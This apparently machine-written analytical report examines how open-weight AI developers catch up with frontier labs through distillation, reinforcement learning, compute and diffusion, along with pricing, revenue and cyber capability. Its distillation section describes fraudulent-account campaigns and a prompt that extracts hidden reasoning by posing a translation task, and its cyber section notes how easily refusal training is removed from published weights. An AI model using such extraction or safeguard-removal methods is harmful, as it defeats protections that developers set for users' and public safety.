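Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights 19 days after Anthropic released Opus 4.8, so Z.ai must have done most of the work on GLM-5.2 before it could study Opus 4.8. Trailing developers can train a model on a rival's outputs, train it on its own attempts at coding tasks that tests can check, build on published papers and weights, hire a rival's staff, or use more computing power. Most developers probably combine several of these methods, which makes it hard to measure how much each contributes.

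### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer that wants a better coding agent might send 100,000 software issues to a stronger model and record every command, edit and explanation it returns. The developer then runs the tests, discards the sessions that failed and trains its own model to predict the text of the remaining sessions, token by token. That model learns to continue a session much as the stronger model would, and the training doesn't require access to the stronger model's parameters.

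Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against its terms of service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that rivals trained directly on Claude's answers, had it write tens of thousands of practice tasks, and had it grade other answers to provide rewards for training.

A model's written reasoning is especially useful to distillers because it shows how the model reached an answer. Anthropic normally shows users only a summary of this reasoning, so distillers look for prompts that expose the full text. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026) quotes one such prompt, which told the model to act as a translator and put its preceding working memory into Japanese.

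Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The company says Chinese developers buy access from resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests.

### Anthropic's accusations and the replies

| Date of accusation | Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets or period |
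|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading |
| 23 February 2026 | Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agentic reasoning, coding, computer use |
| 23 February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding, use of tools |
| 10 June 2026 | Alibaba | about 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million | May to July |

The three developers named in February used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them, according to Anthropic. It traced the accounts to the developers through internet addresses, payment patterns and data attached to the requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours.

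Anthropic made the June accusation in a letter to the leaders of the US Senate's banking committee. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reports about 25,000 fake accounts. At 640,000 exchanges a day, each account averaged only about 26 a day, which a coding agent can produce in a few short repairs. Individual accounts could therefore look like ordinary customers.

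The September figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Сизов reports almost 200 million exchanges across five campaigns. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges cover some of the same weeks as the June figure, so the two can't be added together. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists Zhipu (Z.ai) and Xiaomi among the accused, along with Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek. It adds that some developers fed Claude their own users' conversations or secretly passed customers' requests to it. On 8 September, the US National Security Agency made similar accusations in an advisory that named six Chinese companies.

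DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusations. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article instead quotes Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and said the accusations were meant to hold back China's technology. Distillation is widely used, but that does not rebut the charge of using fake accounts. Anthropic published a description of its evidence but not the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check which company was behind each campaign.

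### How much distillation contributes

Anthropic says the Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but gives no percentage. It supports export controls on chips, and uses this claim to argue that China's progress does not show the controls have failed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the government's advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation matters to China's AI sector. Lambert thinks distillation probably accounts for a large part of how open models keep up, but that it is becoming less important as developers do more reinforcement learning.

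The scale of the campaigns suggests that the accused companies found Claude's outputs valuable. MiniMax, which Anthropic says concentrated on agentic coding, released M2.5 in February and came within a point of Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified. However, the number of exchanges is a poor guide to how well a company's models perform. Anthropic counted 23 times as many exchanges for Moonshot as for DeepSeek, yet Moonshot's April model scored 54 on the Intelligence Index and DeepSeek's scored 52. Z.ai was not accused in February, although its GLM-5 slightly outscored Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the SWE-bench team's own test that month. Anthropic may have missed some campaigns, and it cannot count exchanges with other companies' models.

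If an exchange means one request and one reply, a coding session of 50 steps counts as 50 exchanges, and MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would amount to 260,000 such sessions.

A student model is also unlikely to surpass all its teachers through imitation alone. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every closed model in Amazon's comparison on the coding test DeepSWE, so Moonshot must have added something of its own. Distillation probably helps a follower get near the frontier quickly but explains less of its later progress.

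### Practising on code that tests can check

Reinforcement learning does not require a stronger model to copy. For example, a developer might have its model try to fix the leap-day bug eight times. Two patches pass all the tests and score 1, while the other six score 0, so the average is 0.25. In a simplified version of a common method, training makes the steps in the two successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and the steps in the six failures less likely, with a weight of 0.25. Over thousands of tasks, the model learns habits that lead to patches that pass, such as rerunning the older tests after an edit.

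If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A follower therefore needs many tasks that its model can solve some of the time, reliable tests, and enough chips to run all the attempts. Public code supplies much of the raw material for these tasks. Moonshot used this method to turn Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro.

Lambert contrasts this kind of learning from experience with learning from a teacher. In practice the two overlap, since Anthropic says its rivals used Claude to write tasks and grade answers. Distillation can also help a weak model solve a few tasks, which it must do before reinforcement learning can improve it.

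### Papers, weights and people

Published weights let a follower start from a finished model. Lambert says researchers in the US and China used to work with Meta's Llama models and now mostly use Alibaba's Qwen. He also says Chinese developers deliberately build on each other's innovations, which spreads new methods quickly. However, weights do not include the training data or the practice tasks, so a developer that downloads a model cannot repeat its training.

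Some of the missing knowledge passes from person to person. Lambert says it is accepted in Silicon Valley that employees of rival companies chat with friends about their models' latest technical secrets. Staff who change employers also take such knowledge with them. Nobody has measured how much either contributes, but Anthropic evidently thinks such knowledge is worth protecting, since it removed details from METR's assessment to avoid helping competitors.

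### The "Secret Sauce" study and training compute

Even with the right methods, a follower needs computing power. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and calculated its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, as 6 × parameters × training tokens. They then fitted this equation:

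ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(c) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score corrected for guessing and c is the training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which doesn't flatten near 100% as percentages do. The period term captures progress that all developers share, and the developer term captures a company's own methods, or "secret sauce". The remainder is specific to each model.

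Ten times as much compute raises a score's log-odds by 0.79, enough to lift it from 50% to 69%. Shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024 had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The most efficient developers, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, each got as much from their compute as a typical small developer would from about 60 times as much. Models from the same company also differed widely.

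Mertens and colleagues broke down the rise at the frontier from Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, to GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%:

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress in methods | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Features of the individual model | −1.3 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 |

Extra compute alone would have produced more than the whole improvement. Overall, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance differences at the frontier to compute. Methods mattered much more below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed to score 15% fell 50-fold. The researchers conclude that a developer without enough chips is likely to fall behind at the frontier, though it can reach older levels of capability with little compute.

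OpenAI and other closed developers do not publish their training compute, so the result depends partly on a website's estimates. The main finding held when the study excluded models with estimated figures, but this also excluded the largest closed models. The study also leaves out reasoning models because its data do not include the compute they use while answering.

### Kaplan's case for better methods

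By contrast, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. He wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high.

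Mertens and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.5, from early 2025, used about 10^27.6 operations, roughly 40 times Kaplan's figure. If both numbers are right, developers built much stronger models a year later with a small fraction of the compute, and better methods must account for most of that gain. If the GPT-4.5 estimate is too high, as Kaplan says the estimates for Claude were, Mertens and colleagues overstate the role of compute. Dividing GPT-4.5's figure by ten and leaving the rest of the equation unchanged would reduce the contribution of compute from 2.9 to 2.1.

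The claims conflict less than they appear to, because they mostly describe different models. The study's data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, whereas Kaplan's figures cover 2026, when reinforcement learning and long reasoning were standard. When Mertens and colleagues added ten early reasoning models, they found that frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute remained the largest factor. The claims still conflict somewhat about the years before 2025, if Kaplan's "recent years" include them.

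Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers find better methods by running experiments, which need chips even when the final training run is modest. Having more chips is an advantage whether the main obstacle is finding the method or doing the final run, but the distinction matters more to a follower. If the main obstacle is finding the method, a follower that learns it from a rival can skip the failed experiments and build a similar model with far fewer chips. Learning the method is not enough if the main obstacle is the final run, because the follower still needs the chips to do it.

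Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of performance about sixfold a year. As a rough guide, a follower with the same methods as the leader and a sixth of its compute could therefore reach the leader's present level in a year. A lag of three to six months would correspond to an advantage in compute of only 1.6 to 2.4 times.

### The follower equation

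Gan derives the catch-up formula from an equation for the follower's progress at constant speeds:

follower's monthly progress = a + δG

As in that formula, a is the gain from the follower's own research, G the gap and δ the share of it that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion here covers everything that spreads from the leader, whether through papers, staff or distillation. If the leader advances by v points a month, the gap settles where both move at the same speed:

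steady gap = (v − a) / δ

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader gains 1 point a month, the follower gains 0.6 points a month from its own research, and diffusion closes a tenth of the gap each month. The gap settles at (1 − 0.6) / 0.1 = 4 points, a calendar lag of four months at the leader's speed. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 10 × ln(1 + 0.4/0.6), or about 5.1 months, to catch up. The other rows change one number at a time.

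| Illustration | Steady gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 points | 4 months | 5.1 months |
| Diffusion halved to 0.05 | 8 points | 8 months | 10.2 months |
| Follower's own research halved to 0.3 | 7 points | 7 months | 12.0 months |
| Leader's speed doubled to 2 | 14 points | 7 months | 12.0 months |

A follower can keep learning from the leader even when the gap between them stays constant. In the starting case, diffusion supplies 40% of the follower's progress, and without it the gap would widen every month. The extra lead from a capability jump also fades gradually. If the leader suddenly gains 3 extra points, the gap rises to 7 and takes about seven months to fall to 5.5.

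In Gan's full model, the follower's own research speeds up as its computing power grows and its models improve. In his main scenario, the diffusion rate is 10.6% a month, close to the illustration's, but the follower's own research is much weaker, at 13% of the leader's pace for the same capability and date. Diffusion therefore supplies about four fifths of the follower's initial progress. That share depends heavily on the assumed lag. In a simpler version of the calculation, it is 94% if the follower starts four months behind and 58% if it starts eight months behind.

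### A test with leaderboard ratings

If followers learn from the leader, they should improve more when they are further behind. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) looks for this pattern on LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' replies and vote for the better one. The study covers 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers replaced its top model, and compares ratings in eight categories, including coding and mathematics.

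For every 10 more points by which a developer trailed its best rival in a category, its next model improved by 4.8 more points in that category. Some of this could be chance, because an unluckily low rating tends to be followed by a more normal one. Raman and colleagues corrected for that, and a separate check suggested that such noise would produce only about 1 point of improvement.

A large gap can mean that the developer is weak or that its rival is strong, so they also estimated the two effects separately. Developers improved most where their own previous model was weak. A stronger rival made no clear difference (an estimated −0.08 points per point of rival strength, with a standard error of 0.12). This may be because easy improvements remain wherever a developer has done little work, whatever its rivals are doing.

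This fits poorly with a strong diffusion effect. The developers changed their top models about every three and a half months on average. Over that time, a diffusion rate of 0.1 a month would raise the follower's next model by roughly 0.3 points for each extra point of rival strength, which is outside the 95% interval of about −0.3 to 0.15. However, the calculation removes changes that affect all categories in the same quarter, so it cannot detect a rival's new method that improves everyone's models in every category. The ratings also measure people's preferences between replies, not success at long software tasks.

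Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. But developers kept different strengths, and their profiles were no more alike than randomly shuffled ones. If they had copied a single leader wholesale, their profiles would probably have been more alike.

### Why score gaps shrink while other gaps grow

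A narrowing gap can also come from the choice of measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a leader whose spending on training grows exponentially with a follower on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and shared methods, so the follower's effective compute also grows, but more slowly. On any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, the gap eventually shrinks to zero. On a measure without a limit, the gap shrinks to zero only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. METR's time horizon grows much faster than that, so the leader keeps its advantage on that measure.

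METR's success curve shows how the gap in success rates can shrink even when the follower is not catching up. Suppose the leader has a time horizon of 16 hours, the follower has one of 8 hours, and both curves have a slope of 1. On four-hour tasks, they succeed 80% and 66.7% of the time, a gap of 13.3 points. After both horizons quadruple, the success rates are 94.1% and 88.9%, a gap of 5.2 points, but the gap in time horizon has grown from 8 hours to 32. The follower is still one doubling behind, so if the doubling time is constant, its calendar lag has not changed.

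The measure that matters depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two engineers. One checks an agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time. That engineer will notice less and less difference between the models, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task and will keep benefiting from the leader's model.

The argument concerns the long run, and even a percentage gap usually widens before it shrinks. It also assumes that followers keep getting better methods and hardware. If leaders keep more of their methods secret, followers take longer to catch up.

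### Chip controls and Moonshot's releases

The same distinction applies to controls on computing power. Fogelson and colleagues argue that restricting a rival's chips only delays the rival if the capability has a ceiling, but can preserve a lasting gap if more capability always brings more advantage.

Chinese developers had been able to use Nvidia's chips in overseas data centres without importing them, but the United States has recently tightened its controls. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). In the follower equation, having fewer chips reduces a follower's own research. It can also slow diffusion, because reproducing a rival's method takes computing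 power too. Anthropic says that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That implies a current interval of about six months, which matches the spacing of Kimi K2, K2.5 and K3. Even if each new model were as close to the frontier at launch as before, a 12-month interval would add three months to Moonshot's average lag. The models would probably also be further behind at launch, since Moonshot would have less computing power for research.

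The forecast describes a complete loss of access, but the rule allows data centres to apply for licences. Two weeks after the rule took effect, its effects were not yet visible in any model. The rule could affect open-weight models as a whole less than it affects Moonshot, because Amazon now publishes weights too and the rule does not restrict Amazon's own use of chips.

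## Prices, revenue and market share in coding models

A lead in agentic coding usually lasts only a few months, but it can still earn a lot of money. Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its public share offering that its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

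| Quarter | Revenue | Growth over previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2026 | $4.8 billion | not given | about −$1.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | +$974 million |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | −$567 million |

The first quarter's revenue is from Blodget's *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* (2026). MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) gives a nine-month loss of $1.26 billion, and subtracting the other two quarters from it leaves the first quarter's operating loss.

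### Why growth slowed and the profit disappeared

Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to short-term contracts for computing power, which cost much more than its multi-year ones. It also took a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss is only weak evidence that customers pay too little.

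Lower prices explain only a small part of the slowdown. Anthropic says price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. With that money added back, growth would have been about 52% instead of 47%. The $600 million does not include sales lost to cheaper rivals.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes much of the slowdown to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. Users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. But Astra reached its first customers on 3 September, so it could have affected only the last four weeks of the quarter.

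Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which is roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). 赵 (2026), in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好*, gives $65 billion for the end of July, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives $81 billion for the end of October. These figures imply monthly growth of about 40% until late May, 17% in June and July, and 8% from August to October.

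赵 calculates that growth was only 3.4% to 6.6% a month in August and September. If so, it must have recovered to between 10% and 17% in October. Mowshowitz had expected a recovery in the fourth quarter.

### How much of the revenue comes from coding

The available figures allow only a rough estimate of coding's share. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on business spending on AI, estimates that companies were spending $34.0 billion a year on coding tools by September, 7.7 times as much as a year earlier. Rojas (2026) reports in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex together took $24.0 billion of this. Independent companies such as Cursor and Cognition took the other $10.1 billion.

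Rojas describes one company as far ahead but does not divide the $24.0 billion between the two. If Claude Code earned between half and all of it, it supplied between a sixth and a third of Anthropic's run rate of roughly $71 billion at the end of September. Coding's total share of the run rate is probably higher, because the makers of independent coding tools also buy access to Claude.

Such estimates go out of date quickly. An older one, from PitchBook (2026), put Claude Code's annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion, which is 18% of Anthropic's run rate in February but only 5% of its run rate in late May.

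Other details in the prospectus suggest that coding is important. Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging for tokens and a smaller part from subscriptions. Business users of Claude who do not write code spend less than $75 a month each on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

### Price per token

AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives Claude Fable 5.1's list price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Customers pay far less on average for closed models, probably because much of the traffic goes to smaller models or consists of repeated input, which costs less.

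| Average price per million tokens | Closed models | Open-weight models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, January 2026 | $1.21 | $0.28 | 4.3 |
| OpenRouter, October 2026 | $0.52 | $0.084 | 6.2 |
| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | $0.70 | $0.13 | 5.4 |

OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Its figures here come from *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026), and Menlo's come from *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026).

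The ratio of closed to open-weight prices on OpenRouter rose because open-weight prices fell more (70%) than closed prices (57%). But the price difference shrank from 93 cents to 44 cents per million tokens, so closed developers need to sell about twice as many tokens to earn the same total premium.

### Price per finished task

The price gap is usually smaller per task than per token. In Databricks's test, for example, GLM-5.2 cost about a third less per task than Claude Opus 4.8. Tom's Hardware reports a similar comparison by Mozilla, with data to 1 September. The best open-weight model, probably Kimi K3, was three points behind the closed leader on the Intelligence Index at 60% of the price, and two points behind Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price.

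Developers of closed models have also cut the cost of completing a task. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. According to Artificial Analysis, Meta's Muse Ember scored 36 on the Intelligence Index, against 44 for its Muse Wonder, at about a fiftieth of the cost per task.

A lower price per token does not always make a task cheaper. In the following invented example, a company gives the same kind of job to two models, one priced like Fable 5.1 and the other at a fifth of that price per token. The cheaper model uses three times as many tokens because it takes more steps, and it fails more often.

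| | Expensive model | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens (input / output) | $10 / $50 | $2 / $10 |
| Tokens per attempt (input / output) | 400,000 / 20,000 | 1,200,000 / 60,000 |
| Model cost per attempt | $5 | $3 |
| Success rate | 80% | 50% |
| Model cost per finished task | $6.25 | $6.00 |
| Cost with $15 of human checking per attempt | $25 | $36 |

If a company retries a task until an attempt succeeds, the cost per finished task is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. Counting only model costs, the cheap and expensive models cost almost the same per finished task. If a programmer also spends $15 worth of time checking each attempt, the cheap model costs 44% more per finished task, and it would need to succeed 72% of the time to match the expensive model's cost.

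The cheap model keeps its small cost advantage when automatic tests can check the work. That advantage would be much larger on easy jobs that both models nearly always finish. A company can therefore save money by sending routine work to a cheap model and difficult work to an expensive one.

### Usage shares and what they leave out

Closed models receive most of the money, but on some platforms open-weight models process most of the tokens.

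| Source and coverage | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, US companies, September 2026 | spending on access to models | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% |
| Menlo Ventures, US companies, September 2026 | spending on open models only | Moonshot 61%, DeepSeek 15%, Z.ai 11%, Meta 7%, Alibaba 3% |
| OpenRouter, paid traffic, October 2026 | tokens | open-weight about 70% |
| Vercel AI Gateway, August 2026 | tokens | open-weight 56% |

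The figure for Vercel, another service that connects developers to many models, comes from *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026).

Menlo combined its own market estimates with a survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers, who oversee more than $4 billion of AI spending. The survey leaves out companies in other countries, where open-weight models may be more popular. Menlo discloses that it is an investor in Anthropic. By its figures, open models received only 4% of spending on models, so Moonshot's 61% share of that is about 2.4% of the total.

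OpenRouter counts only traffic through its marketplace, so it misses customers who buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI and companies that run open-weight models on their own machines. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) puts OpenRouter's total for that month at 790 trillion tokens. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was already processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August. At that rate, Fireworks alone handled about 1,200 trillion a month, more than all of OpenRouter did in October.

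A single cheap model can also dominate a ranking based on tokens processed. On OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December, one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 77.8 trillion tokens in a week, six times as many as the next entry. DeepSeek leads that ranking, but Menlo's count of spending on open models has Moonshot first.

In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls all measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". He relies mainly on start-ups that host open models because he has not seen Amazon or Microsoft break down usage of their cloud services by model type.

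### Release intervals of 213, 120 and 51 days

Other developers now catch up with the leaders sooner, but the leaders also release new models more often. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that the average time between releases was 213 days in the early scaling era, 120 days in the reasoning era and, for OpenAI and Anthropic, 51 days in the agentic era.

Dividing the closing times in the same analysis by these intervals shows that an open model matched each era's first closed model after 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 release intervals. The last figure rises to 3.6 if the agentic era starts with GPT-5.2 instead of Opus 4.5. Open developers closed the gap in fewer months, but the leaders still had time for two or three more releases, so a customer who always wants the newest model would not have seen open developers come any closer.

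### The case that models are a commodity

Nicolas rejects the argument that models are becoming commodities, which are products, such as coal or paper, that buyers treat as the same whoever supplies them. The argument is that if several models can do a job about equally well, buyers choose the cheapest, and competition pushes prices down towards the cost of running the models. That cost is also falling, and Nicolas cites estimates that the price of a given level of capability falls ten- to thirteenfold a year. A developer that spent billions on a model would then have only a few months to recover the money.

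OpenRouter's figures lend some support to this view. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) compares a week in early January with one in mid-November. Spending rose 7.6-fold, much less than token use, because the average price fell by 83%. In the latest four-week comparison, token use rose by 39% but spending did not grow.

The same article tracks price elasticity, which measures how strongly demand responds to price. If it is above 1, spending rises when prices fall. It dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth, so lower prices brought in much less additional spending. Part of the drop could come from customers moving to cheaper models, which lowers the average price even if no developer changes its prices.

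赵 sees the same problem in Anthropic's results and argues that token prices are falling faster than the company can turn extra usage into revenue. The prospectus only partly supports this, since price cuts and discounts directly explain about five percentage points of the slowdown.

### The case that customers pay for the frontier

The opposing view is that customers pay extra for each new frontier model because it can do work that earlier models could not, and that a better one is on sale by the time open developers match it. Menlo Ventures summarises this as "money follows capability".

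By the end of April 2026, four open-weight developers had passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on at least one broad index. Anthropic's revenue run rate still rose from $14 billion in February to $47 billion in late May, which suggests that customers did not regard coding models as interchangeable. Its strongest model, Mythos Preview, was not on general sale, so publicly available models such as Opus 4.6 and 4.7 must have earned most of that revenue.

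Between September 2025 and September 2026, open models' share of US companies' tokens rose from 11% to 19%, but their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) puts open-model use at about 2,900 trillion tokens a month. At $0.13 per million tokens, that costs about $4.5 billion a year, roughly a quarter of what Anthropic earned in three months.

That comparison understates the value of open models, because a low price benefits the customer, not the developer. It also leaves out some indirect sales. Cursor, for example, builds on Chinese open-weight models and sells the finished product to programmers.

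New capability also seems to have created demand. Menlo reports that agent traffic on OpenRouter tripled in the week after Opus 4.5 launched. Agent traffic overtook human use in early February, after Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out, and has since grown 37-fold. Google and OpenAI also released new models within a week of Opus 4.5, so Anthropic's model may not account for all of the first rise.

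### Habit, high margins and the cost of staying ahead

Customers may also stay with a leader out of habit. Rojas argues that switching becomes expensive once a team has built its tests and review process around one coding assistant. But Google's share of spending on access to models fell from 21% to 9% in a year, which suggests that many customers can move their spending.

Anthropic's customers may find it especially easy to switch to other developers' models. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports a survey of 162 companies, of which 33% mainly used OpenAI's platform to build and run their agents, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's. A company can buy Claude's tokens but run its agents on another platform, which makes Claude easier to replace. The survey did not measure spending on models, so it does not contradict Menlo's figures.

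Anthropic sells its models for well above what they cost to run, and its margins are much higher than a commodity producer's. Readings of its prospectus put its gross margin, the part of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, at 65% to 85%. The lower figure includes payments to cloud partners and computing power for free users in that cost.

But it spends the surplus on staying ahead. In the first nine months of 2026, it earned $33.2 billion in revenue and spent $34.5 billion, more than half of it on computing and infrastructure. An individual model can be very profitable to run even if the company only roughly breaks even, because each lead is short and the next model costs so much to develop.

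The two views are compatible if they apply to different kinds of work. Routine coding is becoming a commodity, but the most difficult coding is not. Lambert argues that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and that open models then greatly reduce the cost of those tasks. On OpenRouter, closed models process about 30% of the paid tokens but receive 72% of the spending.

Anthropic is relying on that premium to last much longer than any single lead. By the end of September it had committed to pay $447.5 billion for computing and infrastructure before the end of 2030. It owes $69.8 billion of this in the first year and an average of about $116 billion a year after that, which is more than its October run rate of $81 billion.

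## Cyber capability in open-weight models and the time defenders have to prepare

The months when only closed models have a new capability also matter to people who defend computer systems. A model that repairs software well can usually find security flaws in it too. The developer of a closed model can decide who uses that skill and watch for abuse, but it can do neither once it publishes the weights.

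### From fixing bugs to finding flaws

A security flaw is a bug that an outsider can use to make a program do something its owner did not intend. To find one, an agent reads unfamiliar code, guesses where it might misbehave, writes and runs a short test, and revises the guess. The agent in the calendar example tracked down the leap-day crash in a similar way. Zemlin (2026) recalls in *Introducing Project Glasswing*, a Linux Foundation announcement, that models made "a big leap in coding ability" in late 2025. Reports soon followed that they were also very good at finding unknown vulnerabilities.

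CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) allows a rough check of the link between coding and cyber capability. Its coding tests include PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language. Its security tests include ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in exploiting 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and CTF-Archive, a set of 285 hard security puzzles.

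| Model | PortBench | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 80.1% | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0% | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.7% | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 21.4% | 39.3% |

The four models rank in the same order on PortBench and ExploitBench. This is only weak evidence that coding and cyber capability are linked, since a stronger model tends to be better at most things, but the growth rates are also similar. UK AISI calculates from METR's data that the software time horizon at 80% success doubled every 4.2 months from late 2024, compared with 4.7 months for its own cybersecurity tasks.

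Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from developing an exploit, a working way to take advantage of the flaw. Attackers need to do both, while defenders mainly need to find flaws. A working exploit still helps defenders because it proves that a suspected flaw is real, which saves people time checking it.

### Controls that end when the weights are public

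The developer of a closed model can monitor requests, block some of them, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. In June, for example, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. Z.ai could not have done the same with GLM-5.2, because anyone can keep a copy and run it on a private machine. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore calls the risk of misuse from publishing a highly cyber-capable model "persistent and irreversible".

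Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, stays in the published weights, but people who have the weights can often remove it easily. Even when left in place, it is incomplete. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused any of ten exploit-development tasks, which were not framed as malicious.

The remaining controls work only before publication. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights to complete safety work, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (Abdullahi). AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Restoring a missing skill is harder than switching off a filter, although further training might do it. However, Moonshot had already published the weights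 of Kimi K3, the model it used to make K3.1 Pro, and cannot recall them.

### Four months on short tasks, nearly seven in a simulated network

AISI's July 2026 study compares two open-weight models with earlier closed ones, using 70 short tasks that the institute had also given to older models. Eighteen of the tasks need only a general technical background, 25 need one to three years of security experience, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

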